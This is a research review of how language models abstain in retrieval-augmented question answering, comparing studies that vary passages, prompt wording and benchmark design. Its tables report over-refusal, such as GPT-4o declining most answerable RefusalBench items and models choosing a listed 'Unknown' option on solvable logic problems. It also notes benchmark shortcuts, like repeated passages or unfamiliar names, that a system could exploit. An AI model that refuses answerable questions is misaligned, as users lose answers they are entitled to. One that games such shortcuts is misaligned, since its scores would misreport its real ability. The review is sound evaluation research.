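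Some training designs avoid this by making the two groups look alike. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) compares the same question at adjacent levels of evidence, so the question can't reveal the label. In the hardest training set of *The Distracting Effect* (2025), every item has five passages. Half of the items have one relevant passage and four distracting ones, and the other half have only distracting ones, so a model has to find the relevant passage to tell them apart.

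## Science questions with the passage removed, replaced or padded

Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, asked models the same questions with an irrelevant passage and with no passage. On two of their four datasets, all six models abstained more often with the irrelevant passage, even though a model may pick a wrong answer out of it.

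### Four datasets and four conditions

| Dataset | Questions | Answers | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | A tenth of the test set, on Wikipedia paragraphs | Phrases from the text | Half, each with a related paragraph |
| PubMedQA | 500, made from titles of biomedical papers | Yes, no or maybe | About a tenth, where the expert answer is "maybe" |
| BioASQ | 140, written by biomedical experts | Yes or no | None |
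| QASPER | 1,451, written by experts about computer science papers | Phrases, free text, yes or no | About a tenth, with no passage at all |

QASPER, as used here, is open to the empty-context shortcut, just as MTRAGEval was.

For each question, a model received the original passage, no passage, a random passage taken from another question, or the original padded with a random one. The prompts included an instruction to answer "Unanswerable" when unsure. The models were Llama 2 13B, Vicuna 13B (a version of Llama 2 with more instruction training), Flan-T5-XL, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. All six are now obsolete, so their abstention rates are only of historical interest.

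The table covers only questions that the original passage answers. A model that relies on the text should therefore have an abstention rate near 0% with the original or padded passage, and near 100% with no passage or a random one. The rates in the table are calculated from the baselines and changes that Wen and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Passage | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Flan-T5 | Mistral | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
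|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Original | 45% | 21% | 4% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| | None | 60% | 49% | 96% | 13% | 41% | 40% |
| | Random | 100% | 95% | 100% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| | Padded | 68% | 29% | 4% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| PubMedQA | Original | 37% | 62% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| | None | 30% | 89% | 0% | 65% | 78% | 92% |
| | Random | 96% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Padded | 56% | 51% | 0% | 40% | 24% | 25% |
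| BioASQ | Original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | None | 3% | 11% | 0% | 14% | 36% | 46% |
| | Random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Padded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| QASPER | Original | 3% | 30% | 13% | 12% | 15% | 41% |
| | None | 21% | 68% | 78% | 84% | 89% | 98% |
| | Random | 20% | 74% | 68% | 70% | 82% | 94% |
| | Padded | 5% | 43% | 12% | 14% | 20% | 48% |

On SQuAD 2.0 and PubMedQA, every model abstained more with a random passage than with none, often by a wide margin. On BioASQ, five models abstained more with no passage, and Flan-T5 never abstained in either condition. On QASPER, every model except Vicuna abstained more with no passage, though Llama 2's difference was under one point. These figures contradict Wen and colleagues' own statement that random passages produced much more abstention on QASPER than no passage did.

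SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions add a harder comparison, because each comes with a paragraph that can mislead a model into answering. Even so, Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and GPT-4o all abstained more often with the paragraph than without it. GPT-4o abstained 84% of the time with the paragraph and 67% without it.

### An accidental test of the prompt

When Wen and colleagues removed the passage, they also removed the words "using following documents" from the prompt, so some of the difference between the two conditions could come from the change in wording.

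QASPER's unanswerable questions make it possible to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the passage. These questions had no passage, so the "original" and "no passage" conditions both gave the model an empty field, but with different prompts. The random condition used the same prompt as the original one.

| Model | Empty field, prompt mentions documents | Empty field, prompt does not | Random passage, prompt mentions documents |
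|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 30.9% | 34.6% | 48.7% |
| Vicuna | 57.0% | 77.7% | 91.5% |
| Flan-T5 | 87.0% | 84.2% | 86.1% |
| Mistral | 84.8% | 92.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.2% | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

Changing the prompt's wording alone raised Vicuna's abstention rate by 21 points. With the prompt held constant, four of the models abstained more with a random passage than with an empty field, and the rates for Flan-T5 and GPT-4o hardly changed. Whether GPT-3.5 abstained more with a random passage or an empty field depends on which of the two prompts accompanies the empty field. There are only about 145 of these questions, so differences of two or three points mean little.

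The prompt may therefore partly explain the reversal on QASPER's answerable questions. If the new wording had the same effect there, correcting for it would remove the reversal for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 but not for Flan-T5, Mistral or GPT-4o.

One can't apply the same correction to SQuAD 2.0, because its questions are mostly general knowledge and a prompt that no longer mentions documents may lead a model to answer them from memory.

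### Yes-or-no questions and the permission to abstain

BioASQ and PubMedQA both consist of biomedical yes-or-no questions, but with random passages, models abstained 0% of the time on BioASQ and 92–100% of the time on PubMedQA. The most likely reason is again the prompt. The PubMedQA prompt limited answers to "yes", "no" or "Unanswerable". The BioASQ prompt limited them to "yes" or "no" but then instructed models to answer "Unanswerable" when not sure, and the models seem to have followed the first instruction.

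For QASPER, the prompt without a passage also softened "Pay attention to only answer" to "Answer". If the BioASQ prompt changed in the same way, that could explain why some models abstained on BioASQ only when the passage was missing.

Flan-T5 abstained on 0% of PubMedQA questions without a passage, but this result also depends on the prompt's wording. When Wen and colleagues removed the list of permitted answers and kept the instruction about "Unanswerable", Flan-T5 abstained on 84% of the questions. The same change lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 78% to 48%. Replacing "Unanswerable" with "Maybe" lowered Vicuna's rate from 90% to 9%.

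Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three OpenAI models 100 questions with an empty context field. When the prompt included an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on every question and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62% of them. None of the models abstained without the instruction. These results probably exaggerate the instruction's effect, because only responses that began with "abstain" counted, and a model that had not been told to use that word would be unlikely to begin with it.

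Listing abstention as an option can also make models abstain too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on logic problems that ask whether a conclusion is true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. When the prompt offered "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

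Adding "Unknown" to four-option multiple-choice questions had little effect, with abstention rates of 0.2–7.4%. The cause seems to be the kind of problem rather than the layout, since relabelling the true-or-false options as A, B and C barely changed the results.

Models abstain far more often on other multiple-choice questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight recent models on Arctic science, first with the correct option present and then with a wrong one in its place. When the correct option was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the correct option raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 points. The models differed much more in how often they abstained in general than in how they responded to the missing answer.

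Earlier turns in a conversation also affect abstention. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 32 points when the evidence was neutral, and an insistent user raised gpt-oss's rate by 41 points. However, the insistent user asked the model to confirm a claim, and a reply that it could not confirm the claim counted as an abstention.

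### Scores that improve with the wrong passage

Wen and colleagues also scored the answers, using F1 for SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER and accuracy for the other two. A model gets no credit for abstaining on a normally answerable question, even when the question's passage is missing.

| Dataset | Passage | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Flan-T5 | Mistral | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Original | 52 | 61 | 87 | 39 | 60 | 83 |
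| | None | 40 | 37 | 49 | 18 | 38 | 47 |
| | Random | 50 | 49 | 50 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| | Padded | 47 | 60 | 87 | 36 | 58 | 82 |
| PubMedQA | Original | 53 | 36 | 73 | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| | None | 35 | 17 | 57 | 27 | 22 | 16 |
| | Random | 12 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| | Padded | 39 | 41 | 73 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| BioASQ | Original | 99 | 94 | 98 | 94 | 98 | 98 |
| | None | 55 | 61 | 67 | 62 | 52 | 49 |
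| | Random | 35 | 52 | 34 | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| | Padded | 88 | 93 | 97 | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| QASPER | Original | 17 | 31 | 60 | 51 | 58 | 54 |
| | None | 14 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| | Random | 16 | 19 | 23 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| | Padded | 19 | 35 | 60 | 51 | 55 | 49 |

Mistral scored higher on SQuAD 2.0 with random passages (43.1) than with the right ones (38.5). With random passages, it abstained on 84% of the questions. Abstaining was correct for half of the questions in the test, so a program that always abstains would score about 50, as the other five models did.

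On BioASQ, five models scored 33–35% with random passages and never abstained. They may have answered "no" to almost every question, a tendency Wen and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

Padding the right passage with a random one also raised a few scores, including Vicuna's on QASPER by 4.7 points and Llama 2's by 1.9. But padding also filled the empty context fields of QASPER's unanswerable questions, and the abstention rate on those questions then rose by 35 points for Vicuna and 17 for Llama 2. These questions make up about a tenth of the test, so the extra abstentions account for roughly 3.5 points of Vicuna's gain and nearly all of Llama 2's.

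Wen and colleagues also attribute Vicuna's and GPT-4o's gains on PubMedQA to better abstention, but their figures suggest that the models gained by abstaining less often. With the original passage, both refused many questions that it answered, and they refused fewer when the passage was padded.

### Memory and the signal in a wrong passage

Models probably abstained less without a passage mainly because they could answer from memory. Wen and colleagues inspected a sample of cases where GPT-3.5 failed to abstain. Many of the SQuAD 2.0 questions tested general knowledge, such as which German poet was descended from Huguenots. On BioASQ, the model answered about 90% of the sampled questions correctly without a passage.

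When asked "What is a manual application of mathematical steps?" without a passage, GPT-3.5 answered "Calculation". It answered "Unanswerable" when given either the original paragraph on complexity theory or a random one. An off-topic passage may signal that the model should use the text, while also making it clear that the text doesn't help.

This would also explain why QASPER is different. Many of its questions refer to "this study" or "the models", so models can rarely answer them from memory, and the abstention rate without a passage is already high. The random passages come from other computer science papers, and a question about which models "they" used may seem to have an answer in almost any of them. An irrelevant passage can thus make abstention more likely or supply an apparent answer, and passages chosen for their similarity to the question are more likely to supply one.

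### The comparison in later models

Later studies have repeated parts of this comparison, though each changed something besides the passages. The closest is *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026), which tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. Without passages, the model never abstained and got 83.7% of its answers right. With three true but off-topic passages, it abstained every time, even on questions it had answered correctly without passages.

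The result is in the same direction as those on SQuAD 2.0 and PubMedQA, but the model may simply have followed its instructions, which were to answer from its own knowledge when there were no passages and to use only the context when there were. The test also had only 37 distinct questions, all on well-known subjects.

Setiawan found the same order for Phi-4-mini, with passages much closer to the question. On Natural Questions, the model abstained on 66.8% of items without passages, where the prompt told it to abstain if it did not know the answer. It abstained on 99% with five hard negatives and an instruction to abstain when the context was insufficient. On HotpotQA, it abstained on nearly every item without passages and on 100% with hard negatives. The rates with hard negatives cover only a subset of the questions, and here too the prompts differed.

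Joren and colleagues report the opposite. Adding retrieved passages cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suggest that any context at all may raise a model's confidence. But many of these passages contained the answer, so abstention should have fallen. The figures do not isolate the effect of useless passages.

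*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* avoids that problem by using questions that no passage can answer, because they are vague, rest on a false premise or ask about something unknown. It tests nine models on them with and without a search tool. Hermes3-3B, a small model, abstained on 60.8% of the questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models' abstention rates fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points with search.

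Abstention depended more on what the search returned than on whether the model searched. When every retrieved document that bore on the answer seemed to support one, six of the models abstained on only 16–20% of the questions. When all such documents indicated that the question had no answer, these models abstained on 89–99%. Documents indicating no answer made up only 13–22% of the search results for unanswerable questions.

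## How the similarity of wrong passages changes abstention

Most of the comparisons so far changed the questions or the prompt along with the passages. Two experiments from 2026 kept the questions fixed and varied only the wrong passages. In the first, models answering legal questions abstained less often when the passages came from a search than when they were picked at random. In the second, small models answering general-knowledge questions almost always abstained when given similar passages, but often answered when one of the passages stated a false answer.

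### Ten wrong passages, chosen in five ways

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* uses 100 expert-written questions about the Victorian Criminal Charge Book, an Australian guide to criminal law split into 4,876 passages. To make a question unanswerable, the researchers leave out the supporting passage and its topic family, which is every passage under the same section number. If the answer is in section 5.7.3, for example, they leave out all of section 5.7. They choose the ten replacement passages in one of five ways.

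They also made answerable versions, each with the supporting passage and nine distractors chosen in the same way. The last column is calculated from the share of those answerable questions that the models attempted, so it may include a few unreadable responses.

| Method | How it chooses passages | Abstained, supporting passage removed | Abstained, supporting passage included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | 95.0% | 21.5% |
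| GloVe | Compares texts using fixed numerical representations of their words | 90.0% | 29.8% |
| Contriever | Compares whole texts with a neural network | 76.8% | 27.2% |
| BM25 | Matches keywords, giving rare ones more weight | 74.0% | 25.0% |
| Nomic | Compares whole texts with a newer neural network | 73.8% | 25.0% |

Each figure covers 400 responses, from four open-weight models (Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Ministral 3 14B) that each answered the same 100 questions. The models were instructed to use only the passages. The IDK judge, gpt-oss-120b, counted a response as an attempt if the model called the context insufficient but still gave a conclusion. The figures measure only whether the models declined, not whether their answers were right.

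Every context in the table holds ten passages, so the empty-context shortcut does not work here.

The differences between BM25, Contriever and Nomic are too small to mean much with 100 questions. All three led to far more attempts than random passages did. According to the paper, this is because these retrievers find text on the question's topic, whereas the GloVe passages were obviously unrelated.

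That explanation doesn't fit the answerable questions, where GloVe distractors did the most harm. The models abstained on 18.8% of these questions when given only the supporting passage, and on 29.8% when nine GloVe passages were added. It is unclear why obviously unrelated passages would do this, but the 90% abstention rate with GloVe is partly due to the models abstaining more in general. Removing the supporting passage raised abstention by 74 percentage points with random distractors, 60 with GloVe and about 49 with the other three.

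The paper's figures suggest that extra abstention accounts for between half and nearly all of the loss on answerable questions, depending on the method. That much of the loss would remain even if the attempted answers had stayed as good as they were with the supporting passage alone. The paper instead attributes most of the loss to worse answers.

### Answers from passages that should not contain one

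Some of the questions labelled unanswerable may have had answers. For the random, BM25 and Nomic versions, the judge also checked whether the passages supported each attempted answer, and it found full support for 86% of 1,139 attempts. About 229 of these attempts were on questions labelled unanswerable. Even if every attempt on an answerable question was fully supported, about 60 of the 229 must also have been fully supported.

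The judge may have been too lenient, since four judges agreed much less on whether a response was supported than on whether it was an attempt. But a legal guide often states the same rule in several chapters, so removing one topic family would not remove every statement of the rule. A search is more likely to find the remaining statements than random selection is. If that happened here, the fall from 95% to 74% is partly due to mislabelled questions, and the true effect of similarity is smaller.

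### Similar text and suggested answers

*The Distracting Effect* measures how distracting a single irrelevant passage is. The prompt tells a model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer, and the score is the probability that the model outputs something else. Across four sets of general-knowledge questions, irrelevant passages that a search ranked higher were more distracting. Adding a second model to improve the ranking made the top-ranked irrelevant passages even more distracting. Scores from seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters were strongly correlated, so the same passages tended to mislead all of them.

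The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passage. Those that were only on a related topic were the least distracting, and those that suggested a wrong answer with a disclaimer were the most distracting on average. For a question about which film features "On the Road Again", one passage named *Smokey and the Bandit II* but called this a misconception. Three models with 3 billion parameters each were almost certain to answer rather than abstain, while Llama 3.3 70B had only a 4% chance of answering.

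Similarity seems to have a small effect on newer models, at least when the answer is present. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) asked 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents, either on a similar topic or random ones of about the same length. gpt-5-mini's accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower with the similar documents than with the random ones. For gemini-3.5-flash and grok-4.3, the difference was under 3 points and its direction varied. Every question was answerable and a refusal counted as an error, so the results don't show whether these models would abstain if the right document were missing.

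### The same question with five contexts

Setiawan tested three small models on 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. Each question appears in several versions:

| Context | Passages supplied | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | The one or two supporting passages, repeated to fill five slots | Answer |
| Mixed | Supporting passages in three slots, hard negatives in two | Answer |
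| Hard negatives | Five similar passages without the answer | Abstain |
| False answer | One supporting passage with its answer replaced, and four hard negatives | Abstain |
| No passages | None | Not scored |

A program creates false answers by replacing a name with another of the same type, or by changing a number or year. For example, it changes "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" in a passage about who sang a song. The program found an acceptable replacement for 202 Natural Questions items and 330 HotpotQA items.

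This design has a potential shortcut of its own. The answerable contexts always contain a repeated passage, and the other two kinds apparently never do. A program that abstained whenever all five passages were different would always be right about whether to abstain. The models Setiawan tested had no training on the benchmark and probably did not use this cue, but someone building a system for the benchmark could.

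The table gives abstention rates for models instructed to abstain if the context lacked enough information. In the version without passages, the instruction was to answer from memory instead.

| Model and questions | Supporting | Mixed | Hard negatives | No passages | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Natural Questions | 44% | 41% | 99% | 67% | 57% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 37% | 41% | 100% | 95% | 86% |
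| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 11% | 9% | 100% | At most 36% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 11% | 9% | 99% | At most 36% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 9% | 10% | 100% | At most 28% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 13% | 15% | 100% | At most 46% | 81% |

The columns for hard negatives and false answers cover only the 532 questions with a replacement, which were easier than the rest.

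Setiawan reports abstention without passages only for Phi-4-mini. The limits on abstention for the other two models come from a further test, which withdrew a model's answer if it conflicted with a confident answer the model had given without passages. On Natural Questions, this test withdrew Llama's answers to 65% of the questions even when Llama had the supporting passages, so Llama must have answered at least that share without passages.

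Llama and Qwen, like Phi-4-mini, abstained more when given five hard negatives than when given no passages, though the change of prompt may explain much of the difference.

The near-perfect rates with hard negatives contrast with the 74% on legal questions, even though two of the models tested on legal questions are far larger. The kind of question is a likely reason. Setiawan's questions ask for a specific name, date or phrase, and a program checked that this answer was absent. A legal question might ask whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused, and a model could try to work that out from a related rule. Similarity probably matters most when a model can infer an answer that the passage doesn't state.

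### Prompts and checks against false answers

Setiawan compared five ways of deciding whether to abstain. The first three change only the prompt. The fourth is the comparison with the model's answer from memory. The fifth also uses that answer, but abstains if a separate model finds a passage that contradicts it. The rates below are averages over the three models and two question sets.

| Method | Supporting | Mixed | Hard negatives | False answer |
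|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about when to abstain | 8% | 9% | 94% | 42% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 21% | 21% | 100% | 58% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 22% | 24% | 100% | 62% |
| Compare with the answer from memory | 67% | 67% | 100% | 87% |
| Check passages against the answer from memory | 45% | 59% | 100% | 86% |

Even without an instruction, the required response format let models choose "abstain", which may be why they did so well on hard negatives.

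Comparing answers with memory gives the highest abstention rate on false answers, but models also abstain on two-thirds of the questions with supporting passages. The gap between the two abstention rates is only 20 points, compared with 38 for the plain instruction to abstain. By that measure, the comparison made the models worse at distinguishing false passages from true ones.

Memory was a poor guide because the models answered only 12% of the 532 questions correctly without passages. In a diagnostic test with Llama on Natural Questions, Setiawan gave the contradiction check the true answer instead of the model's own. Among questions that Llama could answer from the supporting passages, wrongful abstention fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while abstention on false answers stayed at about 93%. But on mixed contexts, the check still rejected 58% of the questions Llama could answer, perhaps because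 it treated some hard negatives as contradictions.

### HotpotQA's missing passage

With the plain instruction, the models abstained on an average of 80% of the false-answer items from HotpotQA but only 37% of those from Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that replacing a name disrupts the chain of facts in a HotpotQA question, which makes the change easier to notice.

A simpler explanation is that a model may abstain because a supporting passage is missing, without detecting anything false. A HotpotQA question has two supporting passages, but the false-answer version includes only one, with its answer altered. The other four passages are hard negatives, which by definition exclude the second supporting passage.

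A version with one unaltered supporting passage and four hard negatives would show whether the false answer causes models to abstain. If they abstained nearly as often on it, the false answer would not be the reason. The Natural Questions results are a better test of doubt because those questions have only one supporting passage.

### When a model has reason to doubt

The question and the text are enough to show that an answer is missing, but doubting a false answer requires other evidence. Setiawan's items differ in how much of that evidence they include.

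One altered passage names Samuel Adams Brewery as the Republic of Indonesia's opponent, and a careful reader would suspect an error from the text alone. Another says that Jaime Jarrín became President of India in 2017, which a model could reject if it had learned that Ram Nath Kovind did. A third moves Mount Etna's last eruption from 16 March 2017 to 16 March 1997, and a model that has not learned the correct date has no basis for rejecting the new one.

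Setiawan inspected 200 altered passages and judged only 13% to be obviously broken, like the brewery example. Leaving these out barely changed the results.

If nothing in the text or in a model's memory distinguishes a false passage from a true one, the model will abstain equally often on both. It can abstain on every false passage only by also abstaining on every true one. A low abstention rate on such items therefore doesn't show that the model read carelessly.

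The prompts make the scoring harder to defend. Their instructions were to use only the provided context and to abstain if it lacked enough information. A passage naming Anne Archer as the singer contains enough information, so a model that answers "Anne Archer" has followed its instructions. Setiawan still counts this as a failure, but acknowledges that such prompts have models judge whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

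A user would prefer an abstention to a false name, which is a good reason to study the problem, but other benchmarks mark a model correct for repeating false information from a passage. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) also replaces names in passages, but treats the new name as the correct answer. When its altered passage says that the Virgin Mary appeared to Kiyomori at Lourdes, the model should answer "Kiyomori". *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) includes passages that contradict common knowledge, such as a claim that wood is magnetic. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes *FaithEval*, explains that the model must answer from the passage alone.

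Both rules are reasonable for different purposes, but a single abstention score cannot combine them. A benchmark that tests whether models notice missing answers should leave out altered passages or score them separately. A benchmark that tests whether models doubt what they read should tell them that passages may be false, and use only items that give them a reason to suspect it.

Including a true passage with the false one can supply that reason. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) does this and treats conflicting evidence as a separate category from missing evidence, with its own abstention response. If one passage says that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world and another says Taipei 101 is, a model can detect the conflict without knowing which passage is right. It could then search for more evidence or report the disagreement, which it could not do if it had seen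 only the false passage.

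## Three newer benchmarks: DeclineCraft, RefusalBench and AbstentionBench

Three recent benchmarks make unanswerable questions in other ways. The questions in *DeclineCraft* are about things that are newer than its documents. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) edits answerable items until they no longer have a clear answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects existing datasets and adds three new ones, made by deleting most of a problem's text. In each case, a program might be able to tell whether a question is answerable without using its meaning.

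| Benchmark | Unanswerable items | Answerable items |
|---|---|---|
| DeclineCraft | Questions about content added after the documents were collected, with five retrieved passages | Questions about older content, with five retrieved passages |
| RefusalBench | Items with edits that remove or obscure the answer | Items with milder edits that leave the answer clear |
| AbstentionBench (its three new sets) | The final question of a problem, alone | The whole problem |

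### DeclineCraft: questions newer than the documents

*DeclineCraft* uses the Minecraft Wiki, a player-written guide to the video game. The searchable documents are 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, and the unanswerable questions come from 170 pages created after that date. The search excludes the newer pages but still returns five passages for every question, so the empty-context shortcut doesn't work.

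A language model writes both kinds of question in the same way. It starts with a short scenario about a player, based on the older pages. A search then finds related passages, from the older pages for answerable questions and the newer pages for unanswerable ones. The model picks a fact from one of these passages and asks about it. A second model checks whether the older pages contain the answer. The final set has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

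In one unanswerable item, a player jumps a horse over a fence gate and asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on copper horse armor until July 2025. The retrieved passages give values for leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, and a model could mistakenly give one of these as the answer.

*DeclineCraft* reports abstention on unanswerable questions separately from attempts and accuracy on answerable ones. It counts a premise denial as a failure rather than an abstention, because the user may know about an item newer than the model's sources. For example, Qwen3 32B failed when it replied that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game" and so provides 0 points.

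The table averages 27 models, 13 of which ran both with and without extended reasoning. The last column is the remainder.

| Search | Abstained | Denied the premise | Attempted an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% |
| One search | 56.4% | 13.8% | 29.8% |
| Up to two further rounds | 46.4% | 17.5% | 36.1% |

Models thus abstained far more with related but useless passages than with none, as most did on SQuAD 2.0 in the science experiments. The prompts differed here too. Further searches lowered abstention by 10 points and raised accuracy on answerable questions by less than one point. For example, gpt-oss-120b abstained after one search when asked about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it found the page on the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same.

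The strict rule greatly affects some comparisons. Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions after one search, and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. If denials also counted, the rates would be 72.0% and 73.9%. A denial may well mislead the user, but the prompt included no warning that the game might have newer items. A model that denies the item exists has also often detected that its sources don't mention it. The looser rate is probably the better measure of whether models detect the gap, and the strict rate is probably the better measure of whether they report it properly.

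### The effect of the scenario and the search method

The opening scenario makes models less likely to abstain. When the researchers removed it for ten models, average abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, with an increase for every model. They attempted answerable questions about as often as before, so they had not simply become more cautious overall.

One likely reason is that the scenario steers the search towards familiar subjects. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the five retrieved passages included one that the scenario was based on. But the researchers removed the scenario from the model's prompt as well as the search query, so its text may also have distracted the models directly.

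The search method had an effect of similar size. The table covers 12 models. The accuracy figures in the first two rows are averages of the per-model results.

| Search method | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Neural network | 52.2% | 70.6% |
| Both (the default) | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Both, with rewritten queries and a second model to rank the results | 49.8% | 71.4% |

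Better searches seem to make abstention harder, as similar passages did with the legal questions. The most elaborate search method lowered abstention for all 12 models relative to the default, by 5 points on average. This drop is probably real, because the average moved by only 0.3 points between two runs of the default method. The evidence for individual models is weak, since only 3 of 60 comparisons with the default were statistically significant and one model's abstention rate moved by 5.7 points between the two default runs.

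The number of passages matters as well. With ten passages instead of five, average abstention among 11 models fell from 56.8% to 51.7%.

### What the names in a question reveal

*DeclineCraft* trains a simple classifier on the words of each of its questions, without any passages, to test whether the wording reveals the label. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier scored 0.80 on the full wording and 0.57 when words that appear in wiki page titles were removed first.

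The phrasing therefore reveals very little, partly because the researchers rejected questions containing words from a list, such as "new", "recently" or "update". They did not show the list to the model that wrote the questions, because doing so in a pilot had made the phrasing stiffer and easier to classify, with a score of 0.73 instead of 0.64.

The names reveal much more. A program could learn them from other questions, since up to ten questions come from the same page. It might also work without training, by searching the older pages for the name in the question and abstaining if the name was missing. "Copper horse armor", for example, is probably missing from those pages. The classifier was given only the questions, so its score doesn't measure how well such a search would work.

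Checking whether the passages mention the item is a less serious shortcut than looking for an empty field, because a careful reader would also notice that the item is missing. But the unanswerable questions come only from entirely new pages, so most of them should involve an unfamiliar name. The benchmark leaves out questions about new properties of old items, which would be harder because the items' names would appear throughout the older pages.

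Some of the unanswerable questions are also easy to guess. Without any search, gpt-oss-120b scored 19.8% on them, although its training data ended before any of the newer pages existed. *DeclineCraft* attributes this score to correct guesses based on older rules of the game, for example that a new copper tool accepts the same enchantment as an iron one. It keeps such questions and counts the guesses as failures to abstain, because a new item does not have to follow an old rule.

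### RefusalBench: edits at three intensities

Muhamed and colleagues start from 100 questions in Natural Questions, each with one Wikipedia passage, and 100 from the GaRAGe dataset, each with ten passages. Language models then edit these items. An edit may make an item ambiguous, put contradictory facts in the passage or remove a fact needed for the answer. It may also give the question a false premise, or change it to ask for the wrong level of detail or for an opinion.

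Each kind of edit comes in three intensities. A low-intensity edit adds a slight difficulty that a competent reader can resolve, so the model should still answer. It should refuse when the edit is of medium or high intensity. About a third of the resulting 3,106 items are answerable.

One example starts with the question "When did the East India Company take control of India?" and a passage saying that the company gained a foothold there in 1611. The edit shortens the name in the question to "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the passage. This makes it unclear which company is meant, so the model should refuse. The original item is also doubtful, because gaining a foothold in a country is not taking control of it, and a careful model might reasonably decline both versions.

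Muhamed and colleagues used four models to write and check the edits: Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model wrote edits, and an item entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. A human expert later approved 93.1% of the sampled one-passage items and 88.3% of the sampled ten-passage items.

Unanimous approval was a weaker test than it sounds because, in a comparison of matched edits to one-passage items, GPT-4o and Nova Pro approved more than 99% of what they reviewed. Claude and DeepSeek made nearly all the rejections. Claude also judged the models' responses to these items and had the highest refusal accuracy on them, which is a reason to treat small differences between models with caution.

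### Refusing and giving the right reason

The main result of *RefusalBench* is that even the best models had a "refusal accuracy" below 50% on items with ten passages. But this figure requires a model to name the right reason for refusing, by choosing from a list of codes. The plain abstention rates are much higher:

| Model | Passages | Abstained when it should | Also gave the right reason | Abstained when it should not |
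|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 89.1% | 73.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 89.9% | 62.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 95.7% | 51.8% | 62.8% |
| o4-mini | 1 | 78.5% | 52.0% | 17.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10 | 53.0% | 36.1% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 70.3% | 47.4% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 94.0% | 39.9% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 10 | 52.1% | 26.2% | 32.9% |

These models are all out of date. With ten passages, GPT-4o abstained on 94.0% of the unanswerable items but also on 89.1% of the answerable ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Claude 4 Sonnet abstained much less often, and its rates on the two kinds of item differed by 27 points.

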